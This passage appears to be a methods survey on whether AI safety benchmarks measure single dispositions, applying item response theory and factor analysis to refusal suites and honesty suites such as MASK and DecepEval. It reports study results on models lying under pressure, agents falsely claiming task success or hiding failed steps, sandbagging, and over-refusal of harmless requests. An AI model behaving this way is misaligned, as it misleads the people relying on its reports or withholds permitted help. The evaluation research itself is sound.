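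The study used several measures of test awareness, and only one of the 15 correlations between them was significant. Evaluators therefore can't use a single score to adjust for test recognition, the way they might for capability. They would do better to run the same items in test-like and realistic forms and check whether the models keep their ranking.

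## Do refusal suites measure one disposition?

Two item-level studies from 2026 found that models that refuse more of one kind of harmful request tend to refuse more of other kinds too. In both studies, however, a single underlying variable was not enough to explain the answers, even though refusal ought to be the easiest safety behaviour to treat as a single disposition. Developers train for it directly, and several public suites test for little else.

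### Most refusal items no longer separate models

Saturation, where nearly every model passes, limits item-level studies of refusal. Four of HELM Safety's five datasets could plausibly test whether models refuse harmful requests. Stewart and colleagues found that three of them (SimpleSafetyTests, Anthropic Red Team and the harmful prompts from XSTest) had mean pass rates of 0.92 to 0.94 across 81 models. At a pass rate of 0.93, a typical item separates only five or six models from the rest. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 0.67, had enough variation for item-level analysis.

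Spagliardi and colleagues found similar crowding in their pool, where 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on Anthropic Red Team. Their IRT model still spread these 67 over a wide range of estimated ability. That spread may reflect real differences, since a score of 0.957 on 1,000 items means 43 failures and a score of 0.999 means one. But they fitted a single ability to each suite without testing whether one was enough, and they acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait.

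Older over-refusal suites have the same problem. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest prompts, but 15.2% to 45.2% of prompts from FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests. XSTest scores are therefore of little use for checking whether strict models also over-refuse.

### HarmBench with one dimension and with three

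HELM Safety's version of HarmBench has 398 usable items. In the 199 standard items, a user asks directly for something harmful. In the 99 contextual items, the request is part of a longer scenario, and in the 100 copyright items, the user asks for protected text. Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both judge models gave it the top mark.

They hid a random fifth of the answers, fitted IRT models to the rest, and predicted the hidden answers. They did this with five different random splits and scored the predictions by log-loss:

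$$\text{log-loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum \ln p$$

Here $p$ is the probability the IRT model gave to the actual outcome, and lower log-loss is better. Reversing the logarithm turns log-loss into a typical probability, which is easier to interpret. The first row of the table is a baseline that predicts every answer from the overall pass rate.

| Prediction based on | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
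|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate only | 0.63 | 53% |
| One dimension (best version) | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three dimensions (standard, contextual, copyright) | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven dimensions (one per harm topic) | 0.255 | 77% |

The three-dimensional model outperformed the one-dimensional model in all five splits. Extra parameters don't explain the improvement, because the three-dimensional model had fewer (1,039) than the best one-dimensional model (1,275). Still, one dimension and item properties together account for over 80% of the three-dimensional model's improvement over the baseline.

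The ordinary two-parameter model with one dimension had a log-loss of 0.470, which looks like a fitting failure. A simpler version in which all items discriminate equally did much better, at 0.330. The two-parameter model includes that version as a special case, so it should have done about as well. Comparing against 0.470 would more than triple the apparent advantage of three dimensions. Stewart and colleagues sensibly compare against 0.322 instead, and the advantage is about the same when the one- and three-dimensional models both use equal discrimination (0.330 against 0.263).

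The three dimensions are correlated, at 0.785 for standard and contextual refusal, 0.451 for standard and copyright, and 0.603 for contextual and copyright. If models' positions are normally distributed, the stricter of two models on standard requests is also the stricter on contextual ones about 79% of the time. The figure is 65% for standard and copyright requests and 71% for contextual and copyright requests, compared with 50% by chance.

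Because the copyright items differed from the others, Stewart and colleagues repeated the comparison without them. Separating standard from contextual items lowered the log-loss from 0.293 to 0.278, again in all five splits. This raises the typical probability only from about 75% to 76%, so most of the original gap came from the copyright items.

None of this would have shown up in alpha. In Spagliardi and colleagues' data, 17 randomly chosen HarmBench items ranked models much as all 400 did, with a correlation of 0.92. Squaring that correlation gives a rough reliability of 0.85 for 17 items. This implies a mean inter-item correlation of about 0.24 and an alpha of about 0.99 for the full suite.

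### A second disposition, or just similar items?

The better predictions show that items of the same kind share something extra, but not what it is. For copyright, Stewart and colleagues suggest memorisation. A model can't reproduce a text it never memorised, so it could pass without any tendency to refuse. This is plausible, but they didn't measure memorisation. Developers may also train models to refuse copyright requests for legal reasons, separately from training them to refuse dangerous ones. Comparing each model's score with how much of the same texts it can recite under other prompts would help decide between these explanations.

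A model can also pass other items without refusing. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audited 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that a judge had labelled non-harmful, from four fairly small models (3 to 14 billion parameters). Of these answers, 40% were genuine refusals and 51.5% were deflections about language or unusable text. The problem is probably smaller on HarmBench, because HarmBench is in English and refusal was the largest category among larger models. But a weak model could still pass contextual items because it loses track of a long scenario. That would separate contextual items from standard ones even if no second disposition were involved.

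How Stewart and colleagues chose which answers to hide also makes it hard to distinguish a disposition from a family of similar items. When they hid a model's answer to one copyright prompt, its answers to about 80 other copyright prompts remained visible, as did most related models' answers to the same prompt. The 81 models come from only 16 developers, and the pool includes DeepSeek-R1 twice, once with its reasoning hidden. An extra dimension can therefore improve predictions by capturing a shared format or a developer's habits. A harder test would estimate the item properties without one developer's models and then predict those models' answers.

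The strict pass mark may matter too. A cautious answer that one judge marked down slightly counts as a failure, just like full compliance. If such answers are more common on contextual or copyright items, the pass mark could account for some of the separation. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that a different pass mark might reveal differences that theirs discards, and that the result without copyright doesn't establish two distinct constructs. There is much stronger evidence that HarmBench's total combines different things than there is about what those things are.

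### Items that favour one developer's models

Stewart and colleagues also looked for differential item functioning, which occurs when models from two groups have the same overall ability but different chances of passing an item. If an item measures only refusal, models of equal ability should be equally likely to pass it, whichever company built them.

They sorted models into three bands of ability and compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models within each band. The following counts for one item are invented:

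| Ability band | OpenAI pass | OpenAI fail | Anthropic pass | Anthropic fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Middle | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| High | 7 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the bands into one odds ratio:

$$\hat\alpha_{MH} = \frac{\sum_s A_s D_s / N_s}{\sum_s B_s C_s / N_s}$$

For band $s$, $A_s$ to $D_s$ are the four counts from left to right, and $N_s$ is their sum. $\hat\alpha_{MH}$ is unrelated to Cronbach's alpha. Here the ratio is 2.30/0.67, so an OpenAI model's odds of passing are about 3.5 times those of an Anthropic model of similar ability.

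With so few models, large ratios can arise by chance. Stewart and colleagues therefore simulated 5,000 score tables with no developer differences and recorded the most extreme item in each. They flagged a real item only if it was more extreme than 95% of those. When they matched models on overall HarmBench ability, they flagged thirteen items. When they instead matched models on ability within standard, contextual or copyright items, they flagged only one.

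Adding different behaviours together can produce this pattern. Suppose two developers' models have the same overall ability, but one developer's models are stricter about copyright and the other's are stricter about contextual requests. Matching models on their total score makes copyright items look biased towards the first developer and contextual items towards the second. Matching them separately on each kind of item compares models that are equally strict about that kind, so the apparent bias disappears.

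The fall from 13 to 1 makes the explanation look more complete than it is. The study also reports a looser cut-off, set separately for each item, which about 20 of the 398 items should exceed by chance:

| Comparison | Cut-off | Flagged after matching on the total | Flagged after matching within kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Strict | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Loose | 94 | 50 |
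| Closed and open models | Strict | 0 | 0 |
| Closed and open models | Loose | 41 | 37 |

Fifty is still well above 20, but some of the excess may come from shared ancestry, because the simulations treat sibling models as independent once their ability is known. Matching within kinds can also hide a real difference between developers, since the ability estimates use the same items being tested. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that the remaining items are free of developer effects.

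Some developer effects may come from a provider's filters rather than its models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* separates three layers that a benchmark can merge into one refusal rate: an input filter may block the request, the model may decline in its own words, or an output filter may remove the answer. If a company filters requests about a certain topic, its models will pass those items together regardless of their dispositions. Evaluators studying the model should log blocked requests separately.

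### Eight suites and three factors

The second study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, examined a wider range of suites. The researchers collected answers from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks and kept 5,067 items. They estimated one ability per model on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the eight abilities of the 134 models with complete scores.

This procedure treats each suite as one-dimensional, which the HarmBench audit gives reason to doubt. But the two studies may not have used the same HarmBench items. The eight-benchmark study kept 296 items, 196 of them standard. The other 100 are enough to fill either the contextual group or the copyright group, but not both. If the researchers left out the copyright items, as seems likely, they avoided the largest source of extra dimensions.

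One factor explained 47% of the variance in the eight abilities and fitted badly. On RMSEA, a measure of misfit for which values below 0.06 are conventionally good, it scored 0.32. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers preferred three and named them as follows:

| Factor | Suites | Grading method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (in reverse) | Language-model judges |
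| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Similarity to reference answers; trained classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

#### Strictness includes over-refusal

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so models that were strict on one were usually strict on the other. OR-Bench-Hard, an over-refusal suite where models score higher by answering, had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with the other two, so models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

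The three suites together have a mean correlation of −0.18, which gives a standardised alpha of −0.84. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard so that refusals earn credit raises the mean correlation to 0.78 and alpha to 0.91, but a model that refused everything would then get the highest total score. If we apply the calculation from the earlier section on response bias to a correlation of 0.72, readiness to refuse accounts for about 86% of the differences between models. This figure is rough because the harmful and harmless prompts come from different suites and aren't matched pairs.

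#### Why would Do-Not-Answer go with TruthfulQA?

Do-Not-Answer correlated at 0.52 with TruthfulQA, and their joint factor was almost unrelated to strictness (0.01). We would have expected Do-Not-Answer to group with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench instead, because it is a set of harmful requests.

One possible reason is that models can do well on Do-Not-Answer without refusing. In Simhi and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B refused Do-Not-Answer requests much less often than SORRY-Bench ones. If many Do-Not-Answer requests have safe, informative answers, scores on a suite that rewards such answers may depend on a model's knowledge and care as much as on its strictness. That would fit the link with TruthfulQA, but the factor analysis can't confirm it.

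The factors may partly reflect how the suites were graded, which is another reason to be cautious. All four suites on the strictness factor use language-model judges, and no suite on the other two factors does. The only two suites graded by string matching, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, form another factor. A model that declines in unusual words could lose marks on both, which would make their scores correlate whatever the requests were about. This explanation is weaker for TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, which have different automatic graders. The researchers could test the effect of grading by having one judge regrade all the saved answers to the harmful and harmless requests.

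TruthfulQA scores are also noisy on individual items. When the researchers collected answers from the same services again, a typical service's grades changed on 25% of TruthfulQA items but only 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items. They attribute the difference partly to the similarity judge, whose grades are sensitive to its threshold. Random changes like these would weaken TruthfulQA's correlations with other suites rather than create them.

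#### Two factors or three?

The researchers aren't certain that there are three factors. The usual form of parallel analysis retained two, while a version matched to their extraction method retained three. They also fitted IRT models to the items, and two dimensions scored best on BIC, a criterion that penalises extra parameters. On models held out of the fitting, a second dimension improved the log-likelihood by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. Over about 677,000 answers, these gains average 0.022, 0.010 and 0.003 per answer. The researchers consider the finding of at least two dimensions robust and use the third to describe additional structure.

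Each of the two smaller factors depends mainly on a single correlation between two suites, 0.52 for one and 0.58 for the other. Adding a third suite with a different grader to each factor would be a much better test than another fit statistic. The 192 models are also less varied than their number suggests, because 36 come from Alibaba's Qwen family. Holding out individual models leaves many related models in the fitting sample, so the third dimension might disappear if the researchers held out all of a developer's models together.

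### Does strictness carry over to new prompts and other models?

If strictness is a real disposition, it should predict how models respond to prompts they haven't seen. For *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new harmful requests, many based on documented incidents, and compared the results with an existing leaderboard's safety score. They used Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

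The leaderboard's overall safety score had a tau of −0.016 with the new results, no better than chance. That score averages seven tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and two that check their output for harmful language. The average of the seven refusal tests alone had a tau of 0.670, so about 84% of pairs of models kept their order. Models that refused more of the new harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The two rankings correlate at 0.78 among the 14 models in the main results, close to the corresponding figures in the eight-benchmark study.

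The refusal rates carried over less well. GPT-4o scored 97.3% on the leaderboard but refused or safely handled only 68.0% of the new requests. Part of this drop occurred because Deniz and colleagues selected difficult prompts on which other models disagreed. A static refusal score may therefore predict which of two models is stricter but not how often either will refuse.

Deniz and colleagues also say that HELM Safety shows the same harm from mixing constructs, but their numbers don't support this. On ten models, HELM's overall mean had a tau of 0.600 with the new results, while the refusal-only average had a tau of 0.511. Ten models make 45 pairs, so the gap is a difference of two pairs.

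*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) seems to contradict the idea of a common strictness. If models differed in a common strictness, the stricter ones should over-refuse more and comply with fewer harmful requests, so the two rates would have a clearly negative correlation. Across 21 open-weight models, the correlation was only −0.03, and Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that safety is two-dimensional.

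One unusual model strongly influences their result. Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter model from India, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench but still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. Without it, the published OR-Bench scores correlate at about −0.4, just short of significance for a sample this small. The measure of harmful compliance is also noisy. Scores from two judge models correlated at 0.990 for over-refusal but at only 0.356 for harmful compliance. If we treat those figures as reliabilities, the standard correction for noise turns −0.4 into roughly −0.6. This crude estimate suggests that their data are compatible with a common strictness.

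Airavata is still a useful example of a model that refuses often but recognises harm poorly. Al Hasan and Biswas also found that models within a family behaved alike across generations and sizes, so their 21 models are not independent.

### Why the alignment study found one factor

Petrova and Burden's study of 37 alignment behaviours, discussed earlier, found one dominant factor. This conflicts with the refusal studies less directly than it may seem, partly because they analysed averages over many scenarios, while Stewart and colleagues modelled single prompts.

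Averaging can make the HarmBench result look like a single factor too. If HarmBench were reduced to three scores, with the correlations that Stewart and colleagues estimated between the three dimensions, the first principal component would explain about 75% of the variance, the second eigenvalue would be 0.57, and alpha would be 0.83. By the standards of the alignment study, this would count as one construct, even though the three-dimensional model still predicts individual answers better.

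The two lines of research also tested different behaviour. Models averaged 4.65 out of 5 on Petrova and Burden's harmful-content scenarios, the closest equivalent to a refusal suite, so these scenarios did little to separate them. Petrova and Burden's general factor therefore mostly reflects something other than refusing harmful requests.

They had no separate category for over-refusal either. The eight-benchmark study included a suite for it, and that suite's negative correlations are one reason a plain average of the eight scores makes little sense. Including over-refusal doesn't by itself create a second factor, since a factor can have negative loadings. But the negative correlations show that the common factor among refusal suites is strictness rather than good judgement.

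The model pools and judges also differed. Petrova and Burden's closed models averaged well above their open ones (4.05 against 3.41), so differences in overall investment in safety training could have raised scores on many behaviours together. They also used one judge, Claude Opus 4.5, for every behaviour, which may have strengthened the correlations. The eight-benchmark study used different scoring methods for different suites, which may have increased the number of factors. The sizes of these effects are unknown, so it would be useful to grade both sets of answers with the same judges and analyse them for the same models.

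Despite these problems, refusal scores still support some narrower conclusions. A high HarmBench score is good evidence that a model will also be strict on SORRY-Bench and similar suites. A model that is strict about direct requests will usually be strict about requests inside a longer scenario too, though with a correlation of 0.785, exceptions are possible. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) is consistent with this pattern, since it found some internal features common to all kinds of refusal and others specific to particular categories.

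The same evidence gives little reason to infer from a model's refusal score that it handles copyright well, tells the truth, or can distinguish harmful from harmless requests. A developer choosing between two models would learn more from separate scores for direct requests, contextual requests and copyright, along with an over-refusal rate from a suite on which current models still score differently.

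## Do honesty suites measure one disposition?

Psychologists asked the same question about children almost a century ago. For *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, for example by letting them mark their own test papers. Scores from any two situations correlated at about 0.2, so children who cheated in one were only slightly more likely to cheat in another. Hartshorne and May concluded that honest behaviour depends mainly on the situation, and some philosophers still cite these low correlations as evidence against broad character traits.

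Defenders of a general honesty trait can cite the same data. With nine tests and a mean correlation of 0.23, roughly what Hartshorne and May found, alpha is 9 × 0.23 / (1 + 8 × 0.23), or 0.73. Whether that is a lot of honesty or very little depends on what someone wants to predict:

| Known | Predicted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One test | One other test | 0.23 |
| Total of nine tests | One new test | 0.41 |
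| Total of nine tests | Total of nine new tests | 0.73 |

A child's score on one test explains about 5% of the variance in scores on another, but total scores from two sets of nine tests would rank the children fairly similarly. Roger Burton reanalysed the data in 1963 and found some general tendency toward honesty, though too little to sort children into the honest and the dishonest.

Seymour Epstein made the best-known argument for averaging in 1979, when he showed that measurements of behaviour become much more reliable when averaged over more occasions, a result that *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* reviews. But this shows that behaviour is stable over time, not that it is consistent across situations. Suppose children's stable tendencies to cheat on a test and to keep money they find correlate at 0.4, and a single occasion measures each tendency with a reliability of 0.5. The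 observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, so here it is 0.2. Averaging ten occasions of each raises the reliabilities to 0.91 and the observed correlation to 0.36, and averaging more brings the correlation closer to 0.4 but never above it.

Evaluators can average out random variation in a language model's answers by running each prompt many times. If two honesty tests still correlate weakly after that, the weak correlation reflects how the models behave rather than that variation.

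### What do honesty suites score?

Hartshorne and May's tests all involved recognisable dishonesty, but suites for language models differ even in what they count as honest. *BEHONEST* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt at a broad definition with three parts: self-knowledge, non-deceptiveness and consistency. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts only statements that contradict what the model believes as dishonest, and deliberately excludes misleading omissions. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents and includes concealment, such as a report that hides a failed step.

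| What earns credit | Suite | How the score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | TruthfulQA | A sincere but mistaken model fails |
| Not contradicting one's own belief | MASK | A model that dodges the question passes |
| Admitting ignorance | BeHonest, self-knowledge | A model that refuses too readily does well on unanswerable questions |
| Not hiding or misrepresenting the facts | DecepEval | A model that refuses the task can pass |
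| Giving the same answer despite irrelevant changes | BeHonest, consistency | A model that repeats the same lie passes |

These criteria can conflict on a single answer. Suppose a bridge opened in 1931 but a model believes it opened in 1932. If the model answers 1932, it is wrong but honest. If a user insists on 1931 and the model agrees to please them while still believing 1932, its answer is true but MASK would count it as a lie.

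Some evaluators also separate dishonesty from closely related behaviour. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines dishonesty much as MASK does, and lists sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, as a separate experiment. An evaluator who included both in one suite would be assuming that they reflect the same disposition.

### MASK asks first and applies pressure separately

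MASK has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public, each based on a proposition with a known answer. The evaluator asks the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms, and adds two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no proposition. If the answers are consistent, MASK treats the answer as the model's belief. A separate prompt gives the model a reason to state something else, for example by asking it to write a press statement for an organisation that the facts would embarrass.

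A judge model then identifies the answer that each of the tested model's replies commits it to, and a program compares those answers. A statement under pressure counts as a lie if it differs from the model's belief, and a belief counts as an error if it differs from the truth. A model can therefore be wrong without lying, but a test like TruthfulQA can't distinguish the two because it compares answers only with the truth.

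Ren and colleagues measured accuracy and honesty separately in 27 models. Models trained with more computing power tended to score higher on accuracy but lower on honesty, with rank correlations of 0.87 and −0.60 respectively. All of these models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that a suite which scores true answers can reward knowledge and miss dishonesty entirely.

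The pipeline also makes mistakes. Its final verdicts agreed with human labels on 86.4% of 150 checked examples. When Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been true, its answers matched the pipeline's verdicts 83.6% of the time.

#### Fewer lies or more honest answers?

The MASK honesty score is one minus the share of examples on which a model lies, so evasive answers and examples where the model has no consistent belief raise the score. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had both the lowest lying rate in the published results (13.1%) and the lowest rate of explicitly honest answers (13.9%). On most examples, it either gave an evasive answer or had no consistent belief to contradict.

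Across the 32 models with published MASK scores, the ranking by fewest lies and the ranking by most honest answers correlate at only about 0.18, even though both come from the same answers to the same prompts. Anyone who asks whether MASK measures one disposition therefore first has to say which score they mean.

A third option is to look only at examples where a model held a belief and committed to an answer. Llama 3.2 1B lied in 49% of those and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 36%, which reverses their order on the official score. The finding about scale still holds. The 11 least accurate models lied in 44% to 57% of such cases, and 16 of the 21 more accurate ones lied in over 60%. In a similar check, Ren and colleagues excluded examples without a belief, and the negative correlation with computing power weakened but did not disappear.

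GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of examples in a single run, but it lied at least once in ten runs on 63.0%, so its honesty varied between runs on roughly a fifth of the examples or more. When Ren and colleagues used this stricter ten-run measure and also excluded examples without a belief, honesty did not correlate with computing power.

#### Nobody has shown that MASK is unidimensional

Ren and colleagues do not report correlations between items, alpha or a factor analysis. They divide the prompts into six types, including known facts, fabricated statistics and requests for disinformation, and find that no type accounts for a disproportionate share of the lies. But that comparison averages over all the models, so the six types could have identical lying rates even if different models lied on each.

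A simple first analysis would compute each model's lying rate on each of the six types and correlate those rates across models. Item-level analysis would be harder. A model without a belief has neither lied nor told the truth, so the data would have many missing values, especially for weaker models. The "doubling down" items also test whether a model sticks to its own earlier falsehood, so their results depend on the items they extend.

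Some indirect evidence suggests that MASK scores reflect something broader. Ren and colleagues had models choose between outcomes, including ten honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet, and ten dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models that more strongly preferred the honest acts lied less on MASK, with a correlation of about −0.52 in the weaker of two versions. The comparison excluded models whose choices were too inconsistent to describe with a scale of preferences.

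Petrova and Burden's general alignment factor suggests the same conclusion, but it covers much more than honesty. The near-zero correlation between the truthfulness and refusal factors doesn't show whether models that lie in one setting also lie in others.

### BeHonest's three parts pull in different directions

Chern and colleagues objected that earlier researchers had studied honesty-related behaviours separately, rather than as parts of a single construct. They ran their own suite of ten scenarios on nine models from 2023 and 2024. The self-knowledge scenarios tested whether models answered known questions and declined unanswerable ones. The non-deceptiveness scenarios covered two kinds of sycophancy, a set of stories about misleading a burglar or the police, and the party game Werewolf, in which some players must hide their identity. The consistency scenarios covered changes in formatting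 and challenges from the user.

They published an overall score for each part but did not examine whether the parts go together. If all three are scored so that higher means more honest, the rank correlations across the nine models are:

- self-knowledge and non-deceptiveness, −0.85
- self-knowledge and consistency, 0.60
- non-deceptiveness and consistency, −0.37

With nine independent models, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.70 in absolute value to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, so only the −0.85 correlation is significant. Adding up the three parts would combine two scores that rank the models in nearly opposite orders.

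The self-knowledge scores and the scores for not lying both depend heavily on capability, but in opposite directions, so they don't show that models which know their limits are more deceptive. More capable models answered more questions correctly, which raised their self-knowledge scores, and they were also better at lying when a game or story required it. Llama 2 13B lied in only 7% of its Werewolf responses, partly because it tended to reveal that it was a werewolf. Chern and colleagues likewise attribute the low lying rates of two small Llama models in some of the burglar stories to weak reasoning. These lying rates are poor evidence of how honest a model is, because a model may lie to follow the rules or fail to lie because it lacks the ability.

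Scores on scenarios that look alike weren't much more closely correlated. In one scenario, a user states a preference for a wrong answer and the evaluator checks whether the model gives way. In another, which is part of the consistency score, the user responds to the model's answer by suggesting a wrong one. Across nine models, the rank correlation between holding firm in the two scenarios is 0. Llama 3 70B was the second-best model on stated preferences, giving way 33% of the time, and the worst when challenged, keeping its answer only 34% of the time. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relation, but the suite's data give no reason to expect one.

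### A correlation of 0.69 between two scores

A later study seems to give more support to the idea of a single disposition. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models for deception when nothing in the prompt encourages it. Their two measures of deception, which they call intention and behaviour, had a rank correlation above 0.69.

Wu and colleagues use a logic puzzle as their test. The prompt lists facts such as "Lucy can contact Brenda" and asks whether one person can reach another through the chain. The answer is yes in a linked puzzle, where the chain is complete, and no in a broken puzzle, where one link is missing. Each question also has a reverse-keyed version ("cannot contact").

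The intention score is essentially $\log(a/b)$, where $a$ is the share of linked puzzles a model gets right and $b$ is the share of broken puzzles it gets right. A large positive value means the model tends to invent the missing link, and a large negative value means it tends to overlook a real one. The behaviour score is the probability that a model gets a long broken puzzle wrong but then correctly answers a shorter question that depends on the same missing link. Wu and colleagues interpret this pattern as the model stating something it believes to be false.

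Part of the correlation comes from the formulas themselves, because both scores rise when a model makes more mistakes on broken puzzles. Suppose a model solves 95% of linked puzzles and 90% of broken ones, and answers 90% of the short follow-ups correctly whatever it said before. Its intention score is log(0.95/0.90), or 0.05, and its behaviour score is 0.10 × 0.90, or 0.09. If its accuracy on broken puzzles falls to 50% and nothing else changes, the intention score rises to 0.64 and the behaviour score to 0.45.

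Those mistakes needn't involve deception. A model that skims a long list and assumes the chain is complete will fail broken puzzles more often than linked ones, and may well notice the gap when the follow-up points to a shorter stretch. Wu and colleagues accept that neither score is conclusive alone, since a high intention score could come from a systematic mistake and a high behaviour score from guessing. They argue that high values on both are strong evidence of deception, but the skimming model would also have high values on both.

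Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment that is more informative than the correlation. They told two models, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B, that the user had a strong intuition that a path existed. This pushed the intention score towards inventing links but hardly changed the behaviour score. If one disposition drove both scores, we would expect changing it to move both. But the follow-up question came in the same conversation, with the hint still in view. A model that gave in to the user on both questions would be consistently wrong, and the behaviour score doesn't count consistent errors. So the two scores may have responded differently to the hint because of how they are defined.

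### DecepEval with and without a reason to deceive

DecepEval provides stronger evidence about current agents. Xu and colleagues built 1,532 pairs of tasks in which an honest report would be awkward. One tests whether an agent claims to have downloaded a file after a tool reports that the file doesn't exist. Each pair has a neutral version, which gives routine instructions, and an induced version, which keeps the same facts and tools but adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to escape checks, or a conflict between goals.

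The tasks fall into three families: using tools and reporting the results, writing code that has to pass tests, and long workflows in which new facts overturn earlier work. Xu and colleagues tested nine models, and a judge model, Claude Fable 5, decided whether each agent had deceived. Its verdicts matched the majority of human raters on 97 of 100 sampled cases. The table gives deception rates for four of the nine, with the neutral rate first:

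| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% → 36% | 20% → 64% | 58% → 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24% → 81% | 4% → 22% | 22% → 99% |
| GPT 5.6-Sol | 2% → 37% | 2% → 32% | 2% → 48% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6% → 55% | 5% → 40% | 3% → over 99% |

Every model deceived more often under inducement in every family. But the models that deceived most in one family were not always the ones that deceived most in another. Under inducement, DeepSeek V4-Pro had the highest rate of all nine in tool use and the second lowest in coding. The published rates give these rank correlations between families:

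| Families compared | Neutral | Induced |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use and coding | 0.38 | −0.13 |
| Tool use and long workflows | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Coding and long workflows | 0.75 | −0.30 |
| Mean | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Alpha for the three rankings | 0.79 | 0.20 |

An evaluator who ran only the neutral versions would have found a respectable alpha and might have concluded that the tasks measure a single honesty disposition. Giving the same models a reason to deceive on the same tasks lowers alpha to 0.20.

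Nine models are too few to establish that the true values differ by this much, and they aren't independent. Three are Claude models, two are GPT and two are DeepSeek. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 have almost the same profile, with low induced rates in tool use and the two highest in coding, so one developer's training choices account for much of the negative correlation. The correlations are too uncertain to show how many dispositions there are, and the reversals between particular models are firmer evidence.

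#### When does a change of order count?

Suppose a single disposition underlies all the answers, and a more honest model is at least as likely to pass every item. Then the more honest of two models should have the lower expected deception rate in every condition. Making the test harder raises both rates but can't change which model has the lower one. A real reversal between conditions is therefore incompatible with a single scale of this kind.

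Many apparent reversals aren't real. Two models with true deception rates of 40% and 42% will often change places between runs of a few hundred tasks. Ceiling effects make this worse because they leave less room between models' scores. Five of the nine models deceived in at least 94% of the induced long workflows, where Grok 4.5 finished 0.2 percentage points behind DeepSeek V4-Pro, a difference too small to interpret.

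Unequal increases aren't reversals either, but they are easily mistaken for a separate "sensitivity to pressure". Suppose two models sit at 0 and 1 on one honesty scale, and answers follow the IRT curve from earlier with a discrimination of 1. On neutral items with a difficulty of −3, they deceive 5% and 2% of the time. If inducement raises the difficulty to 0.5, the rates become 62% and 38%. One model's rate has risen by 57 points and the other's by 36, even though they differ on only one disposition and keep their order. Models with nearly equal scores on an easy test can therefore score very differently on a harder one.

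None of these explanations fits the results for Grok 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 on long workflows. Under neutral instructions, Grok deceived in 3% of tasks and Opus in 58%. Under inducement, Grok deceived in over 99% and Opus in 83%. If the tasks divide about equally between the three families, each rate has a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points. Even if shared templates doubled that, sampling noise would be very unlikely to produce gaps of 55 and 16 points in opposite directions. A ceiling can shrink the difference between two models, but it can't clearly reverse their order. These two models must therefore differ in at least one thing besides a general level of honesty.

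Refusal is one possible explanation for the reversal with Grok. In a further experiment on tool-use tasks, Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 an incentive to deceive, then added pressure, conflict and opportunity in turn. Its deception rate fell from 58.7% with one inducement to 19.3% with all four, while explicit refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Many of its responses contained safety warnings, which suggests that the combined inducements made the task look like a request to deceive. The model deceived less because it refused more, so it would look more honest on a score based only on deception. The experiment covered one model and one order of inducements, so it can't show that refusal explains the reversal. Recording honest reports and refusals separately for all nine models would show how much of the change in ranking remains among the tasks the agents attempted.

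## What further evidence would justify a single-disposition reading?

A battery can pass every internal check and still fail to track the behaviour it is named for. The clearest example so far is a questionnaire rather than a safety suite. Juan Manuel Contreras wrote 300 items about habits peculiar to language models, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times.

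The answers produced five factors, each with an alpha of at least 0.93. The guardedness factor has 16 items about caution and refusing ambiguous requests, and its alpha is 0.936. All five factors reappeared when Contreras compared two halves of the runs, and again when Contreras averaged each model's answers into a single row.

Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to everyday requests, and 151 people rated 300 of them. If the questionnaire measured caution, models with higher guardedness scores should have received higher guardedness ratings, but the correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick's questionnaire score was slightly below average, but the raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average.

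### How high could the correlation have been?

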